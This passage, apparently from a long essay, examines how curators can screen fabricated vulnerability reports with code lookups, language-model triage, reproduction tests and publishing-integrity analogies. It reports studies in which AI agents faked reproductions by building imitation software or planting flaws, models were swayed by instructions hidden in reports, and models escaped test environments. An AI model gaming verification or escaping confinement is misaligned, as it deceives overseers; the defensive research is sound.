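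Some finders also have good reasons to hide their names. An employer may forbid outside research, or a supplier may threaten to sue. Flock's disclosure policy forbids testing on its customers' working systems, and the security researcher Zach Edwards told Kapko that he expects some people to keep publishing flaws in its products without contacting the company. MITRE notes that finders can contact it for an identifier without restriction "in many jurisdictions", which suggests that some jurisdictions do restrict this. Requiring every finder to show a reply from the supplier would exclude some of the people a neutral CNA of last resort is meant to help.

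MITRE currently requires fairly little identification from individual reporters. Its new request form needs a Google login, which does not have to carry a real name, and the CVE Program asks only organisations to verify a domain. The old form is still available, but the programme plans to retire it.

A finder with no track record could supply evidence instead of identity: a link to the exact line in a tagged release, the input that triggers the flaw, and the output it produced. A curator can check the link in a minute or two and leave the rest to whoever tries to reproduce the flaw. An honest newcomer who has seen the crash already has most of this material. The finder of curl's serious use-after-free worked for Anthropic, but the reproduction would have been just as convincing from a stranger.

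Some honest finders will still be unable to provide enough evidence, for example because the flaw is in an expensive device they no longer have. Another organisation can sometimes vouch for them. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which one CNA took a researcher's complaint about a supplier CNA to MITRE. Such an intermediary can know the finder's identity without disclosing it, and it risks its own reputation if the claim turns out to be invented.

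Curators can use a report's provenance to decide how soon to read it and how much evidence to ask for, but not to decide whether the flaw is real. They could quickly process a request from a verified supplier about its own product, but hold the same claim from a new account until the sender shows where the code is.

Another set of the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* shows that the Board has also considered ways to mark a record's validation status separately from the existing "disputed" label. An urgent claim from an unknown finder could then appear promptly with a note that nobody had confirmed it. The note would help a hospital whose scanner has just opened a critical ticket only if the scanner displayed it.

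## Screening reports for signs of fabrication

When a vulnerability report quotes source code, a curator can run a short script before anyone spends hours on a full check, to find out whether the file, function, line number and fix exist. It is harder to decide what to do when something is missing, because honest finders get these details wrong too.

### Looking up the code

Most open-source projects tag each release, attaching a permanent label to the exact code that went into it. The script should search the tagged version named in the report, since the latest code may contain functions that older releases lack.

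```
function look_up(report, repository):
    if repository has no tag for report.version:
        return ASK "Which release or commit did you test?"

    code = repository at report.version
    problems = []

    for each reference in report:        # a file, function or line
        if reference.file is not in code:
            add "no such file" to problems
        else if reference.function is not defined in code:
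            others = releases that do define it
            add "no such function; found in " + others to problems
        else if reference.line is far outside reference.function:
            add "line does not match function" to problems

    if report names a fixed version:
        changes = differences between that release and the one before
        if changes do not touch the cited code or its callers:
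            add "no matching fix" to problems

    if problems is empty: return CONTINUE
    return ASK problems
```

The script can send a report onwards or back to the sender with a question, but it cannot reject one, because a missing function or a mismatched line number can have an innocent explanation. The finder may have written down the wrong version. Linux distributors often add newer code to older releases, so a function can exist in a distributor's copy of a version but not in the original. Some files exist only after the program is built. SQLite also comes as a single very large source file, whose line numbers won't match those of the separate files in the repository.

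When a report names a function that is missing from the stated version, the reviewer can ask which version the finder tested. If the reviewer also lists the releases that contain the function, an honest finder can answer in a minute. A line number that is off by ten needs no question, because the finder may have added a few lines while debugging.

The script can also pass a report too easily. It should search for the function's definition, because a plain text search might find the name in a comment. Even finding the definition doesn't show that the function behaves as the report claims. Two of the SQLite advisories cited real functions that did not behave as described, and someone had to read the code to notice.

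A report can be genuine even if the file containing the reported flaw hasn't changed. The project may have fixed the flaw by adding a check to a calling function in another file, or it may not have fixed the flaw at all.

A curator can look up much less when a product is closed-source. If the supplier offers the firmware for download, the curator can search it for the file names, web addresses or error messages that the report quotes. Otherwise, only the supplier can check those details, so the curator needs the supplier's help or other evidence from the finder.

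### Versions and batches

A report usually states the affected versions in several places, including the title, description, form fields and perhaps the proof-of-concept output. These versions should match, and the range shouldn't start before the code in question existed. Berger lists conflicting version ranges, empty product fields and missing links to a code change among the warning signs of an invented record. All of these are common in honest reports too. A finder who has tested one version often guesses at the rest, and an unfixed flaw has no code change to link to.

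To find batches, a curator can replace the product names, function names and numbers in each report with blanks and compare what remains. If forty reports share the same headings and most of the same sentences, they probably came from the same tool. This works even when the sender used a different account for each one. A match is a reason to assess the reports together, starting with a few chosen at random, but it doesn't show that they are false. Anthropic's scanner presumably also writes its findings in a standard format, and many projects ask everyone to fill in the same template.

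The results of these checks differ a great deal in what they prove:

| Result | What it establishes | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The central function exists in no version | The flaw cannot exist as described | The finder misnamed the function |
| The function cannot do what the report says | The stated cause is impossible | A real crash has another cause |
| The cited fix changed nothing relevant | There was no such fix | The flaw is real and unfixed |
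| The function is missing only from the stated version | The version or the function is wrong | The flaw exists in another version |
| Line numbers or version ranges disagree | Someone made an error | Everything else in the report |
| Many reports share a template | They probably have a common origin | Any or all of them |

Only the results in the top two rows refute the central claim, and even then the report may be describing a real flaw badly. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) studied 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers rejected about a third of the technical claims and a third of the proposed fixes even in reports they confirmed as valid. Most of the reports concerned ordinary bugs, not vulnerabilities, but a curator who dismissed every report with a wrong explanation would lose real findings.

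### MINT

Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is building a tool called MINT, short for Maintainer-INformed Triage. According to the CVE Program's notes on its July forum, MINT checks whether the files and functions in a report exist, assesses the report's quality and severity against the project's security policy, and writes a summary for a maintainer to confirm. In *MINT*, Ayala describes the tool as a way to support early triage without replacing the maintainer's judgement or searching for vulnerabilities.

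Also using the project's policy is sensible because a report may describe real behaviour that the project has already declared out of scope, which a search of the code would not reveal. Liu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the invalid reports involving AI described intended behaviour, and more than a fifth were out of scope.

Neither description of MINT gives an error rate, so we can't yet tell how many real reports it would delay. The existence check needs the least supporting evidence, because a maintainer can repeat it in seconds.

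### Asking a language model to judge

Curators with long queues may want a language model to screen reports for them. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, tested this on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of which reviewers had rejected. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify each report as valid or invalid from its text alone. On the test portion, it accepted 91% of the valid reports but rejected only about 28% of the invalid ones. About two in three of the reports it rejected were valid.

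GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models would probably do better. But part of the difficulty was missing information. Many invalid reports described real behaviour that the company had excluded from its program, and some relied on screenshots or videos that the model couldn't see. Possibly very few of the 1,400 reports were fabricated, so the study measures how well a model predicts reviewers' decisions rather than how well it detects fabrication.

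Examples of past rejections helped GPT-5 screen new reports. For reports of accidental information disclosure, a common category, the researchers sorted earlier rejections by reason and gave the model the most similar reports along with the new one. The share of invalid reports it caught rose from 29% to 86%, without rejecting more valid ones. About four in ten of its rejections were still wrong. The improvement may be smaller for unfamiliar reports. In one case the researchers describe, the model reached the right answer after retrieving an earlier report that the new one cited.

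Past decisions tend to favor finders with higher reputations. The researchers found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The finder with the higher reputation had the better result in 60% of the pairs, and the finder with the lower reputation did in 25%. Experienced finders may explain themselves better, but if reviewers were lenient with them, a model trained on those decisions will reproduce that leniency.

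Models do much better when they can inspect the code. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) gave a panel of recent models the full repository and told them to demonstrate each reported bug. In one check, a person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts. The person and the panel agreed on 93% of the 131 findings on which both reached a conclusion. The comparison with GPT-5 isn't exact, since these were ordinary bugs and the panel could run programs, but access to the repository probably explains much of the difference. A model that sees only the report has to judge it by how plausible it sounds, and a fabricated report can sound as plausible as a real one.

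In *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations*, Abdullah, Nugroho and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 100 invented CVE identifiers. It did not flag any of them as fake, and it wrote believable advisories for 97. ChatGPT had no database to consult, and looking up each identifier in one would have exposed it as fake.

### When the report misleads the model

Even a model with access to the code has to read the report, and the sender controls the report's contents. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that a candidate report may bias the model that judges it, and recommends checking the report's claims against the repository. In a related experiment, *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) asked models about one CVE record while supplying details of another. The models often treated the details as correct and reasoned from them.

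Severity is especially easy to inflate. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to score the severity of 240 reports from Huntr, a bounty platform for open-source software. The supplier and finder had already agreed a score for each report. The best set-up chose the right severity level for 49.6% of reports, while answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%. Every set-up scored at least 45% of reports too high. When the researchers included an example in the prompt, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

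The researchers trace these errors partly to how finders write. A report may say that a flaw "could lead to" the takeover of an account, and the model scores the takeover as if the finder had shown it. Most of the models tested are old, but a more recent one made the same mistake on an example. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) also found that every model it tested tended to overstate how urgent vulnerabilities were. If a curator sorts the queue by a model's severity score, senders can therefore move their reports to the front by claiming serious consequences they haven't shown.

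Details unrelated to the flaw can also change a model's verdict. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, showed eight models identical code and varied only the surrounding text. Their measure of the shift in verdicts averaged 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for the result of an earlier scan, and 18.4% for a description of the programmer. The changes made models more or less likely to call code vulnerable, but no better at distinguishing vulnerable code from safe code. Curators can reduce this influence by hiding the sender's name, the claimed severity and any earlier verdicts from the model.

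In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had models audit 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, one vulnerable and one fixed in each pair, with notes from an analysis tool. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The false assurances cut the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the check and found it. A fabricated vulnerability report is mostly a false alarm, so a model that can see the code has a fair chance of disputing it.

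A fabricated report may also contain reassuring statements, such as that the finder tested the crash or that a later version fixed it. Liu and Gao did not test such statements, but they did test a remedy that should suit them. They checked each note against the code in a separate request, then showed the model which notes had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model gained half as much, which could have been chance. Telling the models to be sceptical did not work reliably.

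A sender could also hide instructions to the model in the report. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a study of models that sort security alerts, tested this with fixed phrases, such as a request to classify the event as harmless. In the harshest version of the test, a smaller Google model closed one case because of the planted text, while Gemini 4 closed none and grew more suspicious. The study calls this a weak test because a determined attacker would adapt the wording. A report that contains such instructions should be read by a person, not rejected automatically, because a real report about this kind of attack has to quote an example.

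If a curator has to explain a rejection, the model's reasoning must be correct as well as its verdict, because a finder who receives a faulty explanation has good reason to appeal. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' explanations with expert-verified causes, using 228 samples of vulnerable and repaired code. The reasoning was wrong for 30.3% of the correct verdicts. In one example, the model flagged a vulnerable function but identified the wrong line as the cause and described the faulty line as good practice.

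At the July forum, Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA similarly said that models used for automated triage can misclassify findings, fail without warning, or be manipulated. A model is more useful for extracting the checkable claims from a 700-line report. An ordinary script can then look up those claims without using the model's assessment of the whole report.

### How publishers screen papers

Scientific publishing has used automated screens for longer, and some of them resemble a code lookup. In 2021 Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described "tortured phrases", strange substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence. These phrases probably come from software that swaps words for synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism checkers. Cabanac and Labbé's Problematic Paper Screener searches about 130 million papers a week for nine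 kinds of warning sign, including tortured phrases, and people then assess the results.

Anyone can see a tortured phrase in a paper and confirm that no specialist would write it. The phrase is good evidence that software rewrote the text, but the experiment described may still have happened. The closest equivalent in a vulnerability report is a template shared with other reports, which gives some evidence of how the sender produced the text but little about the flaw.

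A better match for the missing-function check is Seek & Blastn, which Labbé developed with the cancer researcher Jennifer Byrne and others. Many laboratory experiments use short strings of genetic code, each designed to detect or switch off one gene. Researchers publish each string along with the name of its target. Seek & Blastn extracts both and compares the string with a public database of known genes. It flags any string that matches a different gene from the one named, or no gene at all. As with a function name, the claim is specific and can be checked against a public reference without repeating the experiment.

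Labbé and colleagues reported two tests of the tool in 2019. In 48 papers they had already studied, 38 of its 39 warnings about wrong strings were correct, but in 155 other papers only 31 of 79 were. The tool also extracted strings less accurately from the second group, reading 70% correctly compared with 89% in the first. By 2022, Byrne's group had used it on more than 11,700 papers and checked its output by hand for over 3,400. They confirmed at least one wrongly identified string in 712 papers.

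A confirmed error means the experiment could not have worked as described, but it doesn't prove fabrication, since an honest scientist can mistype a string or copy a wrong one from an earlier paper. Editors can ask the authors to explain, much as a curator can ask about a missing function.

In a 2026 study in *The BMJ*, Scancar and colleagues tested a text classifier on cancer papers. The classifier flags papers whose titles and abstracts resemble those of retracted papers from paper mills. It doesn't identify a false statement, so editors have less to ask about, and an author can hardly answer the flag except by providing the data.

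STM's Integrity Hub, a screening service that publishers share, can detect when someone has sent a manuscript to several publishers' journals at once, which a single journal would miss. Vulnerability databases could use a similar service, because a finder rejected by one CNA can try another. CNAs would have to exchange coded fingerprints of reports instead of the text, which may describe a real, unfixed flaw. A match would often be innocent, since the rules allow finders to appeal, but the second CNA would know to ask why the first rejected the report.

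### Why an accurate screen can be mostly wrong

Seek & Blastn's warnings were far less reliable in the second group of papers, probably in part because fewer of those papers contained errors. Any screen's warnings become less reliable when the problem it looks for is rare.

Suppose a screen catches 95% of fabricated reports (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of all the others (its specificity). For every 1,000 reports, the results depend heavily on how many are fabricated:

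| Fabricated reports | Fabricated and flagged | Others flagged by mistake | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |

If 20 of 1,000 reports (2%) are fabricated, the screen flags 19 of them, but it also flags 49 of the 980 genuine reports (5%). Only 19 of its 68 flags, or 28%, are correct. For 95% of its flags to be correct while it still catches 19 fabricated reports, it could wrongly flag only one genuine report.

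The classifier for cancer papers has the same limitation. At the higher of its two measured error rates, about 30% of its flags would be false if 10% of cancer papers came from paper mills, and about 60% if only 3% did.

The share of fabricated reports varies widely between queues. It was 54 out of 55 in the SQLite sender's repository, while curl now sees hardly any. If a screen works well when most reports are fabricated, the same screen will reject mostly genuine reports when few are. A curator can track the share by fully checking a small random sample each month, including reports that the screen passed.

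### Rejecting a report or moving it back

Statistical screens should therefore not reject reports. They can reorder them, because a wrongly flagged report then waits longer but still gets read. But if the queue is already six months long, moving a report to the back may leave a serious flaw open for so long that the finder gives up or publishes it. Having a person look at every report within perhaps two weeks would prevent the worst cases.

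The code lookup is different because an honest finder can correct a false flag with a short reply. If 49 genuine reports fail the lookup, the result is 49 emails and some irritation. A curator can justify rejecting a report without running any code once a person has confirmed that its central claim is impossible (for example, because the function exists in no version or frees no memory) and the sender has had reasonable time to correct it. The CVE rules favour assigning an identifier in doubtful cases, but little doubt remains after these steps. If the report includes crash output that looks genuine, the curator should keep it open even if the explanation is wrong.

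Version conflicts, shared templates, missing links and a model's overall assessment can change a report's place in the queue or prompt a question. They should not be enough to reject a report, either alone or combined into a score, because they often share a cause. For example, an inexperienced finder who uses a language model might trigger all of them with one honest report.

Detectors of AI-generated text are unsuitable even for deciding which reports to review first, because whether AI wrote a report has little to do with whether the flaw exists. Liu and colleagues studied 120,918 bug reports and identified 3,000 that involved AI. These were no more likely to be invalid than other reports to the same project in the same quarter. Using AI to write the report had no clear link with validity, but reports where AI was used to reproduce the bug had more than twice the odds of being valid.

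The researchers could count AI use only where someone mentioned or suspected it, so the comparison group must include some hidden use. The share of confirmed bugs was also about 11 percentage points lower among reports in which AI had found the bug. However, most of those reports never received a clear verdict, and a text detector can't distinguish them from reports in which a person found the bug and a model improved the English.

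An AI-text detector would also do little to sort reports. Reports to curl now routinely show signs of AI, so a detector would send nearly all of them to the back of the queue. People who write poor English have good reason to use a model, and they would wait behind anyone who made up a vulnerability without using one.

### How forgers adapt

The lookup works on the SQLite advisories because their sender apparently never ran the same lookup. A forger who knows about the lookup can give a language model the tagged source code and ask it to cite only functions that exist. This takes almost no effort, and the report will then pass every check in the script.

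Little CMS's *Vibe Security Researchers* (2026) shows how easily people can produce false reports without planning to deceive. The maintainer of Little CMS, a library for managing colours in images, added a comment to some harmless code saying that it could overflow. The code looked unsafe, but another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days, reports of a "high importance vulnerability" arrived, with no analysis and no steps to reproduce it. The reports named a real file, function and line. A model that assumes code comments are correct would probably have made the same mistake as the reporters and approved the reports.

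Forgers can also draw on real fixes. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) points out that developers fix many vulnerabilities without announcing them, so a model can repackage one as a new discovery and no public record will contradict it. The maintainer of Little CMS says that this happened to him with CVE-2026-41254, when someone copied the flaw from his fix and then requested an identifier. The flaw existed, though he considers it impossible to exploit, and the report would have matched the cited fix. To catch this, a curator has to compare the dates of the report and the fix and ask what the finder discovered independently.

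Paper mills can evade some of the screens for papers just as easily. Tortured phrases come from crude synonym software, and a modern language model can rewrite a paragraph without producing any. The Problematic Paper Screener remains useful for the millions of older papers, but a low count of tortured phrases in new ones may only mean that mills have changed their tools. Mills can also look up the correct genetic sequences before using them in a paper.

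Curators should still publish the code lookup, preferably as a tool that finders can run before they submit. Honest finders will correct their version numbers, and careless ones may discover that the function their model described does not exist. To pass, a forger has to find real code that plausibly contains the flaw, which is more work than inventing a name, though a language model can do much of it. Template matching is better kept private, because a forger who knows which sentences a curator compares can have each report rewritten.

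## Requiring that a reported flaw be reproduced

A forger can easily fill a report with the names of real functions, but writing an input that makes the program fail on someone else's computer is much harder. A curator can ask for such an input and run it, which security researchers call reproducing the flaw. The CVE Program does not require reproduction.

### What the CVE rules ask for

Under section 4.1 of the CVE Program's current rules (version 4.2.0), a weakness in a product is a vulnerability if someone can exploit it with "a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) must apply that section's guidance before assigning an identifier. Under section 4.2, a CNA should assign one if it "has reasonable evidence to determine the existence of a Vulnerability", the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within the CNA's scope.

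The rules do not define "reasonable evidence". They leave it to each CNA's judgement and suggest consulting other CNAs, or people who know the flaw, when a decision is unusually difficult. They never mention a proof of concept, and the abbreviation "POC" in them stands for "point of contact". Berger noted the same gap in the whole system, where no step between MITRE's public form and a company's scanner requires anyone to reproduce the bug.

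A loose standard of evidence makes some sense for a list that covers everything from phone apps to industrial machinery. A supplier's admission of a flaw is reasonable evidence, and also requiring a working exploit would only delay the warning. The standard is too loose for a stranger's claim about a free program that anyone can run. So far, only the AI companies in the CVE Program's pilot must provide reproducible evidence.

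### How to reproduce a flaw

Suppose the person who reported the flaw in the imaginary image library has sent a picture that supposedly makes version 2.3 write past the end of a block of memory. The curator could test it in five steps.

1. Download version 2.3 from the project's own repository. The newest version may already contain a fix, and installing it by mistake is easy. AI agents did so repeatedly in tests by Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, who built a system called CVE-Genie to reproduce CVE records automatically.
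2. Build the library on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or private files, and disconnect it from the internet before running anything the finder sent. A container is enough for many programs. But containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the computer they run on, so testing a kernel flaw takes a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer.
3. Open the picture with AddressSanitizer switched on. If the library writes outside its memory, AddressSanitizer stops the program and prints the type of error and the chain of functions that led to it.
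4. Compare that output with the report. The type of error and the function should match, and the same picture should cause no error in a version that contains the fix, if there is one.
5. Confirm that an attacker could reach the faulty code. The picture should cause the error when a program opens it in the ordinary way, as a website would open an uploaded file.

The fourth step is easy to skip, because any crash looks like success. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) used *CyberGym*, a benchmark that gives AI agents programs with known vulnerabilities, to study how agents discover flaws. The study counted any crash as a success, even one caused by a different defect. That rule is sensible when the aim is to find flaws, but a curator who followed it might confirm an invented flaw because the program crashed for another reason.

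Many flaws cause no crash, so the curator has to look for some other effect. *One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists suitable evidence for several types of flaw. To reproduce a reported flaw that lets one user read another's files, for example, the tester sets up two accounts, confirms that the product refuses an ordinary request for a file, and then shows that the attack gets it.

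*NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) turns such tests into short recipes that anyone can run with one command. Its main example is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. The recipe starts three virtual machines: a server with the vulnerable version, a customer who sends it a message containing a secret number, and an attacker. The test succeeds if the secret number appears in the data the attacker receives.

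### How a reproduction can mislead

A proof of concept for a library usually includes a small test program that calls it, and the test program may contain the bug itself:

```
char buffer[16];
memcpy(buffer, picture, picture_length);
load_picture(buffer, 16);
```

If the picture is longer than 16 bytes, the second line writes past the end of the buffer. AddressSanitizer correctly reports a memory error, but the library's function, `load_picture`, has not yet run. The curator can see this because the stack trace in the error output includes none of the library's functions.

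AI agents make a more elaborate version of this mistake. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the identifiers of 30 known flaws in routers, cameras and similar devices, with three attempts at each flaw. In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent wrote an imitation of the vulnerable software and attacked that instead. The results often looked convincing, with real crashes and correct attack code. Ullah and colleagues also had to guard against agents that planted the flaw in the product. When a second model objected to an imitation, the first had still not replaced it after five rounds of criticism. Comparing the tested files with the official release would expose both imitations and planted flaws.

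Crash output from the finder proves little, because a language model can write it without running anything. The curator therefore needs to produce the output independently. Even then, an automatic check can accept a script that doesn't trigger the flaw. CVE-Genie's first check for a flaw in sqlparse, a Python library that analyses database queries, only searched the output for the word "RecursionError", so a script could pass by printing that word. The improved check confirmed that a vulnerable version was installed and that the error came from sqlparse's own code.

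Nguyen and colleagues restrict recipes to a fixed set of checks, such as whether a file contains a given text, so that reviewers need not study the attack in detail. This works well against careless authors, but a dishonest one could still cheat. For example, the Heartbleed recipe includes the secret number, so a rigged attack script could write it into the file. The curator can prevent this by choosing a new number for each run and keeping it from the attacker's machine.

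A real crash at the reported location may still have no security effect. The sqlparse flaw makes the library fail when it receives thousands of nested brackets. That hardly matters to someone analysing their own queries, but it could interrupt a service that accepts queries from strangers. The flaw has a CVE record, but its seriousness depends largely on how the surrounding program handles the error.

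The proof of concept may also be malicious. It might steal passwords or attack other machines when a curator runs it, so the isolation in the second step matters even when the report looks honest. During testing, He and colleagues refused to run three scripts because they contained unsafe commands, although their own AI agents had produced them. They also mention an incident in which OpenAI models escaped their test environments and reached systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An agent that reproduces flaws therefore needs to be confined as carefully as the code it runs.

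### What people and AI agents have reproduced

Reproducing a reported vulnerability used to take experts a lot of time. In *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (Mu, Cuevas and colleagues, 2018), analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 published vulnerabilities, or nearly ten hours each. Nguyen and colleagues put the success rate at 54.9%. Reports often left out how to build the software, what else it needed, or how to configure it. Mu and colleagues recommended that security forums change how they collect reports, and that automated tools gather the information that finders commonly omit.

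AI agents now reach a similar success rate for a few dollars per flaw. In CVE-Genie, one group of agents builds the vulnerable product, another writes the attack, and a third writes a script that reveals a secret word only if the attack succeeds. Other agents criticise each stage. The system had up to three attempts at each record. It reproduced 428 flaws, 231 of which had no published proof of concept.

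| Study | What the agents attempted | Reproduced | Average cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 records with public source code | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 110 records for Linux software with a public proof of concept | 60 (55%) | $0.73 |
| He and colleagues | 200 records, mostly for web software | 112 (56%) | $2.79 |

The success rates are not directly comparable because Nguyen and colleagues tested only flaws with a public proof of concept, while He and colleagues deliberately included many that are complicated to set up. For flaws in the Linux kernel, *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.00 to $4.70 per case, including failures. None of the three studies in the table used the leading models of late 2026, so a curator starting now would probably reproduce more flaws.

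CVE-Genie's results also varied by type of software. It reproduced 73% of the flaws in libraries, 45% of those in web applications and 18% of those in desktop programs. It reproduced 3 of 10 use-after-free bugs, the type alleged in the SQLite advisories.

Some of the agents' successes are doubtful too. When He and colleagues replayed 51 claimed successes, they reproduced the effect in 36. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 12 successes by hand and found none wrong, although a few tests later failed on a different system.

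All these studies used published records, most of them presumably genuine, so they did not measure how often an agent would "reproduce" an invented flaw. This could happen often if agents build an imitation when they run into difficulty. The rejected SQLite records would make a good first test.

### The bill for a year

CNAs are on course to publish about 124,000 records in 2026. Trying to reproduce the flaw in each would cost about $340,000 in model fees at CVE-Genie's average cost per record, less than a twentieth of the NVD's 2023 budget. At the lower cost in Nguyen and colleagues' study, the total would be about $90,000. People working at the 2018 pace would need 1.2 million hours, or about 600 full-time staff for a year.

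Curators would have to test reports, which outnumber finished records. The curl project confirms about one report in six as a vulnerability. If that ratio held everywhere, curators would need to test about 740,000 reports a year, at a cost of roughly $2 million.

Staff time would cost more than the models. If agents failed on half of the 124,000 records and a person spent two hours on each failure, the follow-up would take 124,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 60 people. Many of the products would also be impossible to test this way, unlike those in the studies, which mostly had public source code.

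It would be cheaper to ask the finder for a recipe that reproduces the flaw, which an AI agent can help write. The curator then only has to inspect and run it, which requires no language model.

### Reproduced, refuted or undetermined

A failed reproduction is weak evidence of fabrication. Suppose 20 of 100 reports are fabricated, and an agent reproduces half of the genuine ones and none of the fabricated ones. It will fail on 60 reports, and 40 of those will be genuine.

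Many attempts to reproduce a flaw fail for reasons that have little to do with the flaw itself. *FORGE* (2026) reports that of CVE-Genie's 413 failed attempts, 198 ran out of time or money, 110 never got the product working, and 52 had other technical errors. A better system can succeed where an earlier one failed. He et al. retried 79 flaws that CVE-Genie had not reproduced and succeeded with 34.

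A curator therefore needs three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Evidence needed | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | The curator's own test shows the claimed effect in the named version, by a route open to an attacker | Record what was tested and proceed with the identifier |
| Refuted | The code or a test shows that the central claim is impossible | Give the reason and let the finder answer |
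| Undetermined | Neither of the above | Tell the finder what is missing, or ask the supplier |

The SQLite advisories show why the distinction matters. None of the six proofs of concept that Berger tested caused a crash, but a different input might still have triggered a flaw. The tests alone would have left all six claims undetermined, whereas reading the source code refuted them.

Under the current rules, a CNA that makes a reasonable effort but cannot decide whether a reported flaw is real should assign an identifier. If reproduction became the normal test, forgers could exploit this rule by inventing flaws in products that few people can test. But refusing every undetermined report would keep real flaws in those products off the list.

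The curator's response should depend on why the evidence is missing. If the product is free and runs on an ordinary computer, the curator can reasonably expect the finder to supply working steps to reproduce the flaw, and can hold the report until then. If the curator has no practical way to test the product, they should allow another form of verification, such as confirmation from the supplier or from a second organisation that owns the product.

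### Flaws that are hard to reproduce

Flaws in devices are especially hard to reproduce. To test a router without buying one, an agent has to find its firmware (the software inside the device), unpack it and run it on a computer that imitates the router's hardware. In *ReproBench*, the models succeeded in only 8 of 150 combinations of model and flaw, with three attempts at each. The firmware often failed to start because it needed settings stored in a part of the device that the computer lacked.

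Some of those failures occurred because agents gave up too early. For one flaw in Xiaomi devices, 14 of 15 runs assumed that the firmware was unavailable and wrote an imitation. The remaining run checked Xiaomi's website and found that anyone could download the firmware. Agents did reproduce a MikroTik flaw, which they could test because the company offers its router software as a virtual machine. Other suppliers could make claims about their devices easier to check by doing the same.

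A virtual machine can't reproduce hardware flaws, such as a chip that leaks secrets through tiny differences in its power use. Reproducing those requires the physical device and often special equipment.

Flaws in cloud services are harder to reproduce because the software runs only on the operator's computers. CNAs are not allowed to refuse an identifier solely because a product is a cloud service. But attacking a live service without permission may be illegal and could expose customers' data. The operator can also fix the flaw overnight, leaving no vulnerable version to test. A careful finder can use two accounts of their own and save every request and reply, but this record could be fabricated, so the operator's confirmation is much better evidence.

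A race condition is a flaw that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, such as when one part of a program frees a block of memory just before another part reads it. If that happens once in 1,000 attempts on average, a curator who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing, and reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 attempts. A finder can make the flaw appear more often by adding a short pause to the code. This is fair evidence if the finder discloses the pause and the same order of events could occur without it, but it doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

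Curators can often test closed-source products to some extent. They may be able to install a trial version and see whether it crashes, but they may miss harmful memory errors without AddressSanitizer, which normally has to be built into the program from its source code. The supplier can run the full test but may have reasons to deny the result. A national response team that has a copy of the product could also check whether the flaw can be reproduced.

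### Keeping the exploit private

A working reproduction helps attackers as well as curators. If every CVE record had to include one, attackers would receive tested instructions while many users were still installing the fix. The rules require a public reference, but it can contain much less than a working exploit.

Keeping the exploit private offers less protection than it used to. Of the flaws for which the NVD linked no proof of concept, He and colleagues reproduced 53%, compared with 64% of those for which it did. In a test by Ullah and colleagues, agents that received only the CVE description reproduced 9 of 15 flaws, although the researchers had chosen flaws that were easy for their system. Attackers can use similar agents. Secrecy may matter more before a fix is available, because a published fix shows where the flaw was.

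A curator could keep the instructions for reproducing a flaw private until users have had time to update, and in the meantime publish the version tested, the result and who ran the test. Readers would have to trust the curator for a while, but they could still distinguish tested claims from copied ones. Attackers would try to steal a collection of instructions for exploiting unfixed flaws, so the curator should delete each set when it is no longer needed or leave it with the finder.

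### What journals learn from the raw data

Medical journals similarly choose between reading a summary and asking for the evidence behind it. A clinical trial paper usually gives averages for each group of patients. The authors often keep the individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient.

John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, examined 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between 2017 and 2020. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* reports that he found false data in 73 of them (14%) and judged 43 (8%) to be fatally flawed "zombie" trials. He found false data in 44% of trials with individual patient data but only 2% of those without it. The 44% figure also appears in *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)*. A spreadsheet of patient data can reveal copied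 rows or impossible values that are not visible in an average.

If false data were equally common in both groups, Carlisle would have missed about 95% of it when he had only the summaries. The true figure is probably lower, because the journal did not choose at random which authors to ask, and the trials with spreadsheets may already have been more suspicious. The results also depend on one person's judgement. Even so, the gap is a strong argument for asking for the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how the journal later did this for nine months. For each trial sent for peer review, an editor emailed the authors to request the patient data and statistical code, and sent one reminder.

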